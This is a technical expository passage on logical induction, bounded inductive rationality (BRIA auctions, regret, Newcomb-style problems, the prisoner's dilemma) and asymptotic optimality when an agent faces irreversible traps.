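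The limit of one share also matters. Without it, a trader could buy 10 shares at 0.40 and sell them at 0.60, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It would profit on every batch, but its possible loss just before each sale would be 4 dollars, then 38, then 378. Because this possible loss grows without bound, the trader does not exploit the prices.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

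Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm has three parts: the first limits the traders' losses, the second merges the traders into one, and the third sets prices that the merged trader cannot exploit.

**Budgeter** shrinks a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a budget of b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $1 and the trader is already down $0.40 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $1.20 there, Budgeter halves the order, because only $0.60 remains. If the trader has used up its budget in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Budgeter does not change the orders of a trader that never comes close to its limit.

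**TradingFirm** combines the traders. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for as many steps as its polynomial allows. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The k-th trader joins on day k as a series of copies with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and the copy with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most 2 dollars. If any trader on the list exploited the prices, one of its copies would gain without limit while the others lost at most 2 dollars, so TradingFirm would exploit the prices too. The reasoner therefore only has to defend itself against TradingFirm.

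**MarketMaker** receives the firm's rule for the day and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose the market has only one sentence. If the firm would buy at 0.50 and sell at 0.70, and its rule is continuous, then it does neither at some price in between.

With many sentences, the firm's orders for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The proof then uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. (Shares and prices have different units, but only the direction of the change matters.) Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either does not trade a given sentence, buys it at 1, or sells it at 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

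If trading strategies can be discontinuous in prices, suitable prices may not exist. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50" when its price is below 0.50 and sell it otherwise. The sentence is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells, so the trader profits at any price.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but does not provide it, and its prices may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries finite tables of rational prices one at a time, checks each against every way of marking the traded sentences true or false, and accepts the first at which the firm can gain no more than 2^−n dollars on day n. For just 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ tables, each with about a million cases to check. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because by day 100 the permitted gain is below 10⁻³⁰ dollars.

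The firm's permitted gains over all days total less than 1 dollar, so it never exploits the prices, and neither does any trader on its list. MarketMaker never checks whether a sentence is true, and proofs affect the prices only through the traders and their budgets. A trader that bets on falsehoods runs out of money and loses its influence, while a trader that bets on theorems can afford larger orders.

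### What the criterion implies

The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" approaches the sum of their prices, since otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the cheaper side and selling the other.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price went to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on. It would spend no more than 1 dollar and own ever more shares, each worth 1 dollar in some plausible world. A trader that sells shares in a similar way keeps the price from going to 1. The limiting prices can also be used to predict data, as in Solomonoff induction. If the language contains one symbol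 for each bit of data, and the axioms don't constrain these symbols, the limiting prices give any string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it.

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Each single case can still be proved by running the program. On day n, someone asks a logical inductor whether the output on input n will be 0, 1 or 2. From some day onward, the inductor gives "yes" a probability close to 1, even if the deductive process needs a billion more days to confirm it. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner", by which they mean only that the n-th question is answered by day n. They set no limit on how many questions may pass before the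 answers become good.

**Pseudorandom frequencies.** The usual version of the Ackermann function gives 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and a number far too long to write out for n = 4. Let the n-th sentence be "the digit of π at the n-th of these positions is a 7". If no efficient method can pick out cases in which 7s appear more or less than 10% of the time, the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to 0.10. If the price kept dropping to 0.08, a trader could profit by buying shares at that price, because they pay 0.10 on average.

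The choice of digits matters because a program can calculate the n-th digit of π in time polynomial in n. If a reasoner kept giving 10% to "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n, a trader could calculate each digit and bet on it with certainty, so a logical inductor must learn those digits. For a single sentence, such as the one about the 87,653rd digit, the criterion only requires the price to converge to 0 or 1. It does not require a price of 10% on any particular day.

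The proof also shows how slow this kind of learning may be. The proof's trader limits its risk by holding at most one share's worth of unsettled bets. Once it has bet on the fourth digit, it must wait for the deductive process to reach that digit, and no physical computer will ever run the process that far. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose some of their traders to keep the proofs simple, and that cleverer traders could profit sooner.

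**Calibration.** If the reasoner gives about 80% probability to infinitely many sentences in a sequence, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The fraction may not converge. For example, suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π decides whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The reasoner can do no better than give each sentence 50%, but after a long true block, most of the sentences it gave 50% will have been true.

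**Self-trust.** A logical inductor's probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current probability for φ is low. It also doesn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average, because it would already have adjusted them. Both properties hold for sequences of sentences, with errors that shrink to zero.

Sentences about the reasoner's own prices test this, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.80". If the reasoner becomes confident that the sentence is true, the price rises above 0.80 and the sentence becomes false. The price converges to 0.80, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it will fall on.

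With 0.50 in place of 0.80, this is almost the program that defeats every computable predictor by outputting whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. Even a logical inductor's price stays near 0.50 forever on every such sentence, so its error stays near one half. This still meets the logical induction criterion because no efficient trader can profit from the errors. Prices that no efficient critic can exploit may therefore still be far from the truth when the errors are too hard to predict.

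### Two different time limits

The claim that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the reasoner puts a polynomial limit only on the critics, so the reasoner need not be efficient. A trader with the limit n³ may take a million steps on day 100 and a billion on day 1,000. The reasoner only has to be computable, so it must produce each day's prices in a finite number of steps, however large. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the pairing as a computable reasoning process against polynomial-time trading strategies.

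The 2016 paper gives no running time for its algorithm. The time depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists programs and MarketMaker lists price tables, and Garrabrant and colleagues left both orders unspecified because they cared more about clear proofs than about speed.

Better engineering could not make a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic run in polynomial time. Suppose its prices were computable in polynomial time, and consider again, for each day n, the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". A trader could calculate that price in advance and know whether the sentence is true. If it is true, a share will pay 1 dollar, and the trader buys one for less than 0.50. If it is false, a share will pay nothing, and the trader sells one for at least 0.50. Either way, the trader gains at least 0.50. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it can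 make unlimited gains with limited risk. A logical inductor, like a universal predictor, must therefore use more computing time than the programs it competes with.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the construction would work equally well if the traders were limited to linear time or n² steps instead. The resulting reasoner would be faster but would miss patterns that take longer to detect.

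### Why there is no timetable for theorems

The weights in TradingFirm do give an explicit bound on each trader's gains. The firm gains less than 1 dollar in total, and the other copies lose at most 2, so the k-th trader's copy with budget b can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. The smooth version of the 0.40 and 0.60 trader needs a budget of 1 dollar and earns at least 0.10 per swing. If it is first on the list, it gains at most 12 dollars, so the price can make at most 120 such swings after the trader joins. If it is 100th, the bound is about 8 × 10³¹ swings. As with Nakkiran's universal learner, the order of the list has little effect in the limit but largely determines what happens at finite times.

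This bound limits the number of swings, but not when they happen. The last one could come after any number of quiet days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for theorems, no logical inductor can do better. Suppose a computable function f gave a deadline, so that for every theorem φ and every margin ε, the price of φ stayed above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). Then we could find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

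1. Look through all proofs for a proof of φ.
2. For ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, calculate the prices of φ on days after the deadline, and look for one that is 1 − ε or lower.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because every deadline holds. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, and the price of φ converges to a limit below 1, by the argument about independent sentences. If that limit is 0.99, for example, the price passes the test for ε = 0.05 but fails for ε = 0.005, and the second search finds the failure. One of the two searches therefore always stops and gives the right answer. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, so no such f exists.

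The result doesn't depend on how much computation the reasoner uses per day. For any computable deadline, the reasoner will still assign some theorem too low a probability after the deadline passes.

Logical induction shares this weakness with the reasoner that waits for proofs, which has no computable deadline either because no computable function of a theorem bounds the length of its shortest proof. The result rules out a single computable rule that sets a deadline for every theorem, but not useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying how a logical inductor's running time trades off against its speed of convergence, and leave the question open.

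### Drawbacks and faster versions

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical". It wastes computation, and its guarantees either hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on when they take effect. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, as an ideal from which others might derive practical methods.

They also check the logical inductor against 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and find that it has 12. One of the other five is that the reasoner's confidence in a true generalisation approaches certainty as it sees more of its instances, which is impossible for any computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit. For example, a logical inductor learns to expect that no search of any given length will find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic,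 but its probability that the axioms are consistent stays below 1.

Two more are missing because of how the algorithm works. It is not efficient, and it cannot focus its computation on a question that matters. For example, someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it spend its time on related sentences. This second gap is serious for an agent, which has to decide what to think about as well as what to believe.

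It is uncertain whether a logical inductor can reason sensibly about what would follow if a true theorem were false, as mathematicians could with Fermat's last theorem before anyone proved it. It may do so while the proof is still out of reach, but nobody has proved that it does. How well it uses old evidence is also uncertain, because although it can use old data to support a newly noticed pattern, it finds patterns only by trying every program. Garrabrant and colleagues also note in the 2017 paper that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent.

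In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a faster version that would use a limited domain and a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, and would replace the exhaustive search for prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. They had not tested whether it would learn logical patterns well.

The same construction does give a finite guarantee if we fix the traders and the number of days in advance. Suppose 1,000 traders each have a budget of 1 dollar and a weight of 1/1,000, and the market runs for 1,000 days. Together they can cost the firm at most 1 dollar. If MarketMaker lets the firm gain at most a tenth of a cent per day, the firm's total gain is also at most 1 dollar. No trader can then gain more than 2,000 dollars, which limits the smooth trader to 20,000 swings. That many swings can't occur in 1,000 days, so the guarantee doesn't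 constrain this trader until the market runs much longer.

With ten traders, the limit falls to 20 dollars, or 200 swings, which is few enough to restrict the prices within 1,000 days. But the reasoner is then protected against only those ten traders, and any other program may exploit it. The reasoner also still has to find the prices. A tolerance of a tenth of a cent is far easier to meet than one of 2^−1,000 dollars, but the number of price tables still grows exponentially with the number of sentences, and nobody knows an efficient method for finding such fixed points in general.

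## What changes when the reasoner must choose and not only believe?

A logical inductor can test an untried trader by giving it a budget so small that its bets hardly move prices. The results of those bets still show whether the trader is any good. Advice about what to do is harder to test. If a program recommends scrapping all batteries older than 20 months and the warehouse keeps them, nobody finds out whether the advice was good. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes this difference in an interview for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research. An agent sees only the reward of the option it takes, so it can test a recommendation only by following it. This is acceptable only if the agent can survive following bad recommendations.

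*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents in this position. Roughly, a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) does not overestimate its rewards, and it tests every hypothesis that repeatedly predicts higher rewards than the agent expects.

### Two choices that Bayesian decision theory cannot guide

Under Bayesian decision theory, an agent takes the option with the highest expected reward according to its probabilities. Suppose one option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π and the other pays 0.6 for certain. As in Savage's example, the agent can follow the theory only by calculating the digit and taking the first option if it is 1. That calculation is probably out of reach. An agent that cannot predict the digit better than chance should presumably take the 0.6, because the first option is worth only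 0.5 to it. The theory does not permit this reasoning, because it does not allow a probability of one half for a mathematical fact.

More computing power would solve that problem, but not the one that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

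No deterministic agent facing this offer can know the value of both options and always take the better one. If it chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so it should have chosen a₁. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so it should have chosen a₀. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but the players in any strategic game are in a similar position, because each player's reward depends on others who are trying to predict that player's choice.

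### The two conditions

In this theory, an agent makes a sequence of decisions. In each round, it chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent, in that it recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The hypothesis class can be any set of such hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit.

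The **no overestimation** condition requires that the agent's estimates minus its rewards, averaged over the first T rounds, not exceed zero in the limit as T grows. An agent can meet this by always estimating 0, so the condition does not constrain the agent's choices.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens only finitely often, coverage requires nothing of the agent. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the rewards minus the promises over these tests. This record must fall towards minus infinity when viewed only at the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

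An agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a higher reward only if it keeps gathering evidence that the hypothesis does not deliver what it promises. Coverage raises the agent's estimates to the highest promised reward that is actually delivered. Because the agent must not overestimate, its actual rewards must then rise to the same level.

A simpler rule would be to try different policies and favour those that earned more. Oesterheld and colleagues show how biased testing can make this rule fail. Suppose the agent alternates between low rounds, where it chooses 0.1 or 0.4, and high rounds, where it chooses 0.6 or 0.9, and it receives the number it picks. One policy always takes the larger number. The other takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the larger number. If the agent tests the first policy only in low rounds and the second only in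 high rounds, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Promises remove this bias. A hypothesis that recommends the larger number and promises exactly that number never breaks its promise, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has wealth in a virtual currency and bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n.

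Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round and has only two hypotheses. The first on the list, the risky one, recommends a₁ and promises 1, while the second, the safe one, recommends a₀ and promises 0.5. In the table, each round's allowance arrives just before the bidding.

| Round | Wealth, risky | Wealth, safe | Winner and bid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Risky, 1.00 | 0 |
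| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Risky, 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | Safe, 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Risky, 0.58 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | Safe, 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.65 | Safe, 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Risky, 0.51 | 0 |

The risky hypothesis loses everything each time it wins, and then has to save up allowances until it can bid more than 0.5. Because the allowances shrink, each wait is about 65% longer than the last. After round 7, it next wins in rounds 12 and 21, and it wins about 27 times in the first million rounds. It never stops winning, so the agent makes the wrong choice infinitely often, but in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

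The proof that this agent does not overestimate tracks how much wealth the hypotheses can lose. A hypothesis cannot bid more than its wealth, so it never goes into debt, and all the winners together can lose no more than the allowances they received. A winner's loss in a round is its bid minus the reward, which is the agent's overestimate. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the allowances over a million rounds add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

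The auction also guarantees coverage, meaning that if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often. Suppose instead that it won only finitely many auctions. After its last win, its allowances would accumulate until its wealth exceeded 1, enough to back any promise. It would then win the next time it promised more than the agent's estimate, a contradiction. Whenever the agent still rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth must be below its promise, and so below 1. Its losses must therefore have used up nearly all the allowances it has received, and those allowances grow without limit.

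### A digit of π or a sure payment

Suppose the bet on π is repeated, and round t offers a choice between a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a sure payment x, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. Always taking the sure payment earns 0.55 per round on average, and always taking the digit earns 0.5 if the digits are evenly split. Oesterheld and colleagues use two kinds of hypothesis to derive what a BRIA must do.

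1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Its record is 0 on every test, so it never falls, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round onward, the agent's estimate is at least x.
2. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the test rounds are unrelated to the digits, each test earns 0.5 on average, and the record rises by about 10 for every 1,000 tests. From some round onward, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5.
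3. In the limit, the estimate is at least 0.5 when x is 0.3 and at least 0.8 when x is 0.8. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must reach at least 0.65.

An agent that cannot predict the digits can earn 0.65 only if, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, it takes the digit when x is 0.3 and the sure payment when x is 0.8.

The second step depends on the digits being pseudorandom. The agent decides when to test, so the digits must be unpredictable to any program with as much computing time as the agent, which has slightly more than the hypotheses do. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the digits of π meet this condition.

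Repeated Simplified Adversarial Offers need no such assumption. Following the safe hypothesis always yields the 0.5 it promises, so the agent must come to earn at least 0.5 on average. It earns nothing whenever it takes a₁, so it must take a₀ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. More generally, if a BRIA can efficiently find an option with a guaranteed reward in every round, and can efficiently calculate that reward, it comes to earn at least that much on average. This protects it in the long run against schemes that extract money from it bet by bet.

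Neither result settles how an agent should choose in the single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit. If later problems do not depend on earlier choices, an agent could make absurd choices on its first million problems and still be a BRIA.

### How much computation a BRIA needs

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that a BRIA needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it covers. If every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t) in round t, the auction can run in time of order g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like. For example, if the hypotheses are limited to t² steps, t² log log t steps are enough for the agent. The auction starts with a few hypotheses and adds others gradually, so in each round it only has to run the current ones, find the highest bid and update their wealth. A logical inductor has to search for prices that balance all its traders' orders, which takes far longer.

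Theorem 2 shows that some extra time is unavoidable, using the same argument that defeats every computable predictor. Suppose a BRIA ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, and that infinitely often it had at least two options and an estimate below 1. Then some hypothesis could run the agent's own program in each of those rounds, recommend an option that the agent does not take, and promise a reward of 1. The hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never test it in those rounds and so would fail to cover it.

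Despite the low overhead, the agent can take a long time to do well. If the number of hypotheses in the auction grows like log t, as in Nakkiran's universal learner, the k-th one joins only after about eᵏ rounds. The allowances can cause a longer delay. Suppose an established hypothesis keeps bidding 0.5, and the tenth hypothesis recommends an option that always gives a reward of 1. The tenth cannot win until its allowances add up to 0.5. With allowances of 1/(n·i²), that takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

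Larger allowances shorten the wait but lead to more bad choices. Allowances of 1/(√n·i²) also meet the proof's requirements, and they cut the tenth hypothesis's wait to about 660 rounds. But the limit on total overestimation over a million rounds rises from 24 to about 3,300, and the risky hypothesis in the earlier example would win about 4,000 rounds instead of 27. The hundredth hypothesis would still need about 6 million rounds to reach a bid of 0.5. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld names the same two factors: how long the auction takes to explore a good hypothesis, and how much other exploration it funds in the meantime.

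Oesterheld and colleagues' theory requires only that an agent learn to choose well in the limit. It does not determine how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. They write that a theory that did so "cannot exist", but they give no proof. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, in contrast, sets a standard for a fixed machine, but programs that meet it are generally hard to design.

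### The dispute over regret

Vanishing average regret is the established standard for a learner with limited hypotheses that must choose repeatedly. No deterministic agent can achieve it in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent that takes a₀ in a fraction f of the rounds earns an average of f/2 per round. With each round's payoffs held fixed, always taking a₁ would have earned f, and always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2. The average regret is therefore the larger of f and 1/2, minus f/2, and its lowest value is 1/4, when f is 1/2. An agent that always takes a₀ has twice as much regret as the agent with f = 1/2, but also earns twice as much.

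The usual remedy is to let the agent randomise in a way its environment cannot predict. The environment can still run the agent's program, but only with different coin flips. If the agent takes a₀ with probability p, the average reward for a₁ is p. At p = 1/2, both options have an average reward of 1/2, so the expected regret is zero. But the agent would get a higher average reward, 0.5625 per round, at p = 3/4.

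Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring rational agents to randomise. They concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently, using hardware generators or video input, but they don't want a theory of choice to depend on that. Their stronger objection, which applies even when independent randomness is available, is that minimising regret can mean minimising reward.

Their example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the original as a choice between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one that contains a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the variant, an agent takes option a₁ with probability p and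 option a₂ otherwise. Option a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2, and option a₂ always pays p/4 more. The expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, and the regret is p²/4.

| Probability of a₁ | a₁ pays | a₂ pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret has to learn to take a₂ and earn 0.25. A deterministic BRIA learns to take a₁ and earns 0.75, because it always receives 0.75 when it follows a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises that reward. If both options paid 1/4 + p/2, every agent would have zero regret, although their rewards could range from 0.25 to 0.75.

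Defenders of regret can reply that the reward for a₂ is never lower than the reward for a₁, and is higher whenever the agent has any chance of taking a₁. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have disagreed about whether to take only the opaque box, as BRIAs do. The objection to regret also does not apply when rewards do not depend on the agent's probabilities, since lower regret then means higher reward. In that case, regret has a large practical advantage, because many regret-minimising methods have explicit bounds for a finite number of rounds. Oesterheld himself calls regret minimisation "a compelling criterion" in the AXRP interview and thinks that too few researchers in his field know about it.

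Regret can also be defined without holding payoffs fixed in hindsight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses hypotheses that describe the environment only partly, each giving a set of possible outcome distributions for every action. An adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for the action taken. Regret is measured against the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. On this definition, a learner that never randomises has no regret if it always takes a₁ in the Newcomb variant, because its reward is then 0.75, and a₂ would give it 0.25. Much of the dispute is therefore about which alternative to compare the agent with, and comparing it with guaranteed rewards is close to the standard that a BRIA meets.

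Kosoy and Pathak prove that when rewards and the unknown constraints on average outcomes are both linear, a polynomial-time learner can keep this regret to √T after T rounds, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. No learner can make regret grow more slowly than √T. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists for them unless one exists for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

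They require regret to grow no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1, because a guarantee that average regret will eventually vanish is too easy to meet. An exponential-time learner can meet that guarantee in polynomial time by postponing its long calculations until it has more data, much like the "cheap trick" that Papazov and Flammarion describe, but it may then take exponentially longer to learn anything. The BRIA criterion also sets no rate, and the auction can similarly keep its overhead low by delaying hypotheses.

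### When two BRIAs play each other

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that in a two-player game, agents that meet their criterion (BRIAs) can converge to play arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee by sticking to one action.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 0.6 each, two defectors earn 0.2 each, and a lone defector earns 1 while the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee 0.2 by defecting. Suppose both agents estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 99% of the rounds without testing any hypotheses. They run tests in the remaining rounds, which are chosen at random in a way that the hypotheses can't predict. When one agent tests a hypothesis whose estimate is above 0.5, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and estimates a reward of 1 therefore earns only 0.2 in each test, so its record falls without limit. Both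 agents are BRIAs, and they cooperate almost all the time.

Regret minimisers always end up defecting in this game, so Oesterheld and colleagues count the result in their theory's favour. But the result also exposes a gap in the coverage requirement, because the agent must run tests but can choose when to run them. Defecting in an ordinary round would have earned the full 1 that the hypothesis promised. The theorem shows that cooperating BRIAs exist but leaves open whether two given BRIAs will cooperate.

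### Plans that take more than one step

A BRIA is myopic, meaning that it aims only at the current round's reward. If taking a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers every reward for the next 1,000 days, it still learns to take the blue box. When time divides into separate episodes, an agent can avoid this by choosing a plan for the whole episode as a single decision. For tasks that never restart, Oesterheld suggests in the AXRP interview that hypotheses could bid on the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and that the agent could pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. He had not worked this out in detail. One complication is that a hypothesis would have to allow for others winning later auctions and interrupting its plan.

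*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* shows why it is hard to decide who should own a plan that is under way. If the owner never has to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can buy long plans cheaply and use the steady income to keep everyone else out. If the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, others can take only the plans that turn out well. Suppose an action pays 15 or 5, depending on a coin flip the next day, and a sensible bidder offers the average, 10. If the coin lands heads, a second bidder buys the plan for slightly more than 10. If it lands tails, the first bidder keeps the plan and receives 5. The first bidder therefore gets back only about 7.5 on average. Bidding less doesn't help, because the forced sale price falls too. An owner who paid b gets back about (b + 5)/2 on average, which covers the cost only if b is at most 5, so an alternative action worth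 6 could win the auction over this one, which is worth 10.

Competition for the resale could solve this problem. If several bidders see the coin land heads, they push the price up towards 15, and the first owner again receives about 10 on average. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes an auction for multi-step tasks that relies on such resales. At each step, the highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner, collects the reward of its action and then receives the next winner's bid. As in the BRIA auction, no bidder can offer more than its wealth. In equilibrium, each bid equals the total reward that the bidder can expect from that point on, so a bidder can profit from an early step whose reward comes much later. The paper reports no experiments. It also leaves open how to list an infinite set of bidders and distribute their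 starting wealth, choices that also largely determine how long a BRIA takes to find a good hypothesis.

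## What does guaranteed eventual success cost when mistakes are permanent?

A boundedly rational inductive agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects, and after a bad test it always gets another round. Many real decisions can't be retried. If the warehouse program also controlled the battery chargers, it might have to burn down the warehouse to learn that a setting causes fires. The ruined warehouse is a trap, a state from which an agent cannot recover the reward it could have had.

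### Two buttons

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in every round. The safe button gives a reward of 0.5. The first press of the risky button fixes the reward for that round and every later one, whatever the agent does next. That reward is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds until it first presses the risky button.

Suppose the agent presses the safe button for s rounds out of T before its first risky press. In the good world, it loses 0.5 in each of those s rounds, so its regret is 0.5s. In the bad world, it loses 0.5 in each of the other T − s rounds, so its regret is 0.5(T − s). The two regrets add up to 0.5T. If the agent randomises, its expected regrets also add up to 0.5T, because the average value of s is the same in both worlds. The agent therefore loses at least 0.25 per round on average in at least one world, however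 large T is. No policy's average regret goes to zero in both worlds, and more computation cannot help, because only the risky press reveals which world the agent is in.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar pair of environments. In one, the first action gives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The other environment swaps the effects of the two actions. Every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

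A Bayesian agent that assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to the good world expects an average reward of 0.4 per round after pressing the risky button and 0.5 per round without pressing it. It learns nothing by waiting, so these expectations never change and it never presses the risky button, however much it values future reward.

| Policy | Regret per round, good world | Regret per round, bad world | Average, if the good world has probability 0.4 |
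|---|---|---|---|
| Never press the risky button | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Press it at once | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Toss a coin once to decide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent avoids the button because the damage would be permanent. If pressing the button in the bad world reduced the reward to 0 only for that round, a single test would carry an expected loss of 0.3 and an expected gain of 0.2 for every round from the test onward. Any agent with at least two rounds left would then press the button.

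### Judging an agent from where it stands

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than vanishing regret. It requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two forms of it. Both depend on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy for the true environment, starting from the same history. A policy's value is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment in a given class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of the gap over time shrink to zero, which allows serious mistakes in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

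An agent that presses the risky button at once satisfies even the strong form of asymptotic optimality in both worlds. In the bad world it earns nothing after that, but neither would any other policy. An agent that never presses it has a gap of 0.5 forever in the good world. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button eventually, and it does so in the bad world too because it can't tell the worlds apart beforehand. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal after it has entered an inescapable "hell". *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on software for testing such agents, recommends taking the criterion "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

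Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, whichever computable way of discounting later rewards is used. The argument is simplest with geometric discounting, where each round counts for, say, 90% as much as the one before. Suppose one button pays 0.5 and the other pays 0. Each press of the second button opens a gap of at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing it. The class also contains an environment that is identical up to the last such press, but in which the second button pays 1 from then on. The agent never presses that button again, so it never discovers the change, and its gap stays at 0.5.

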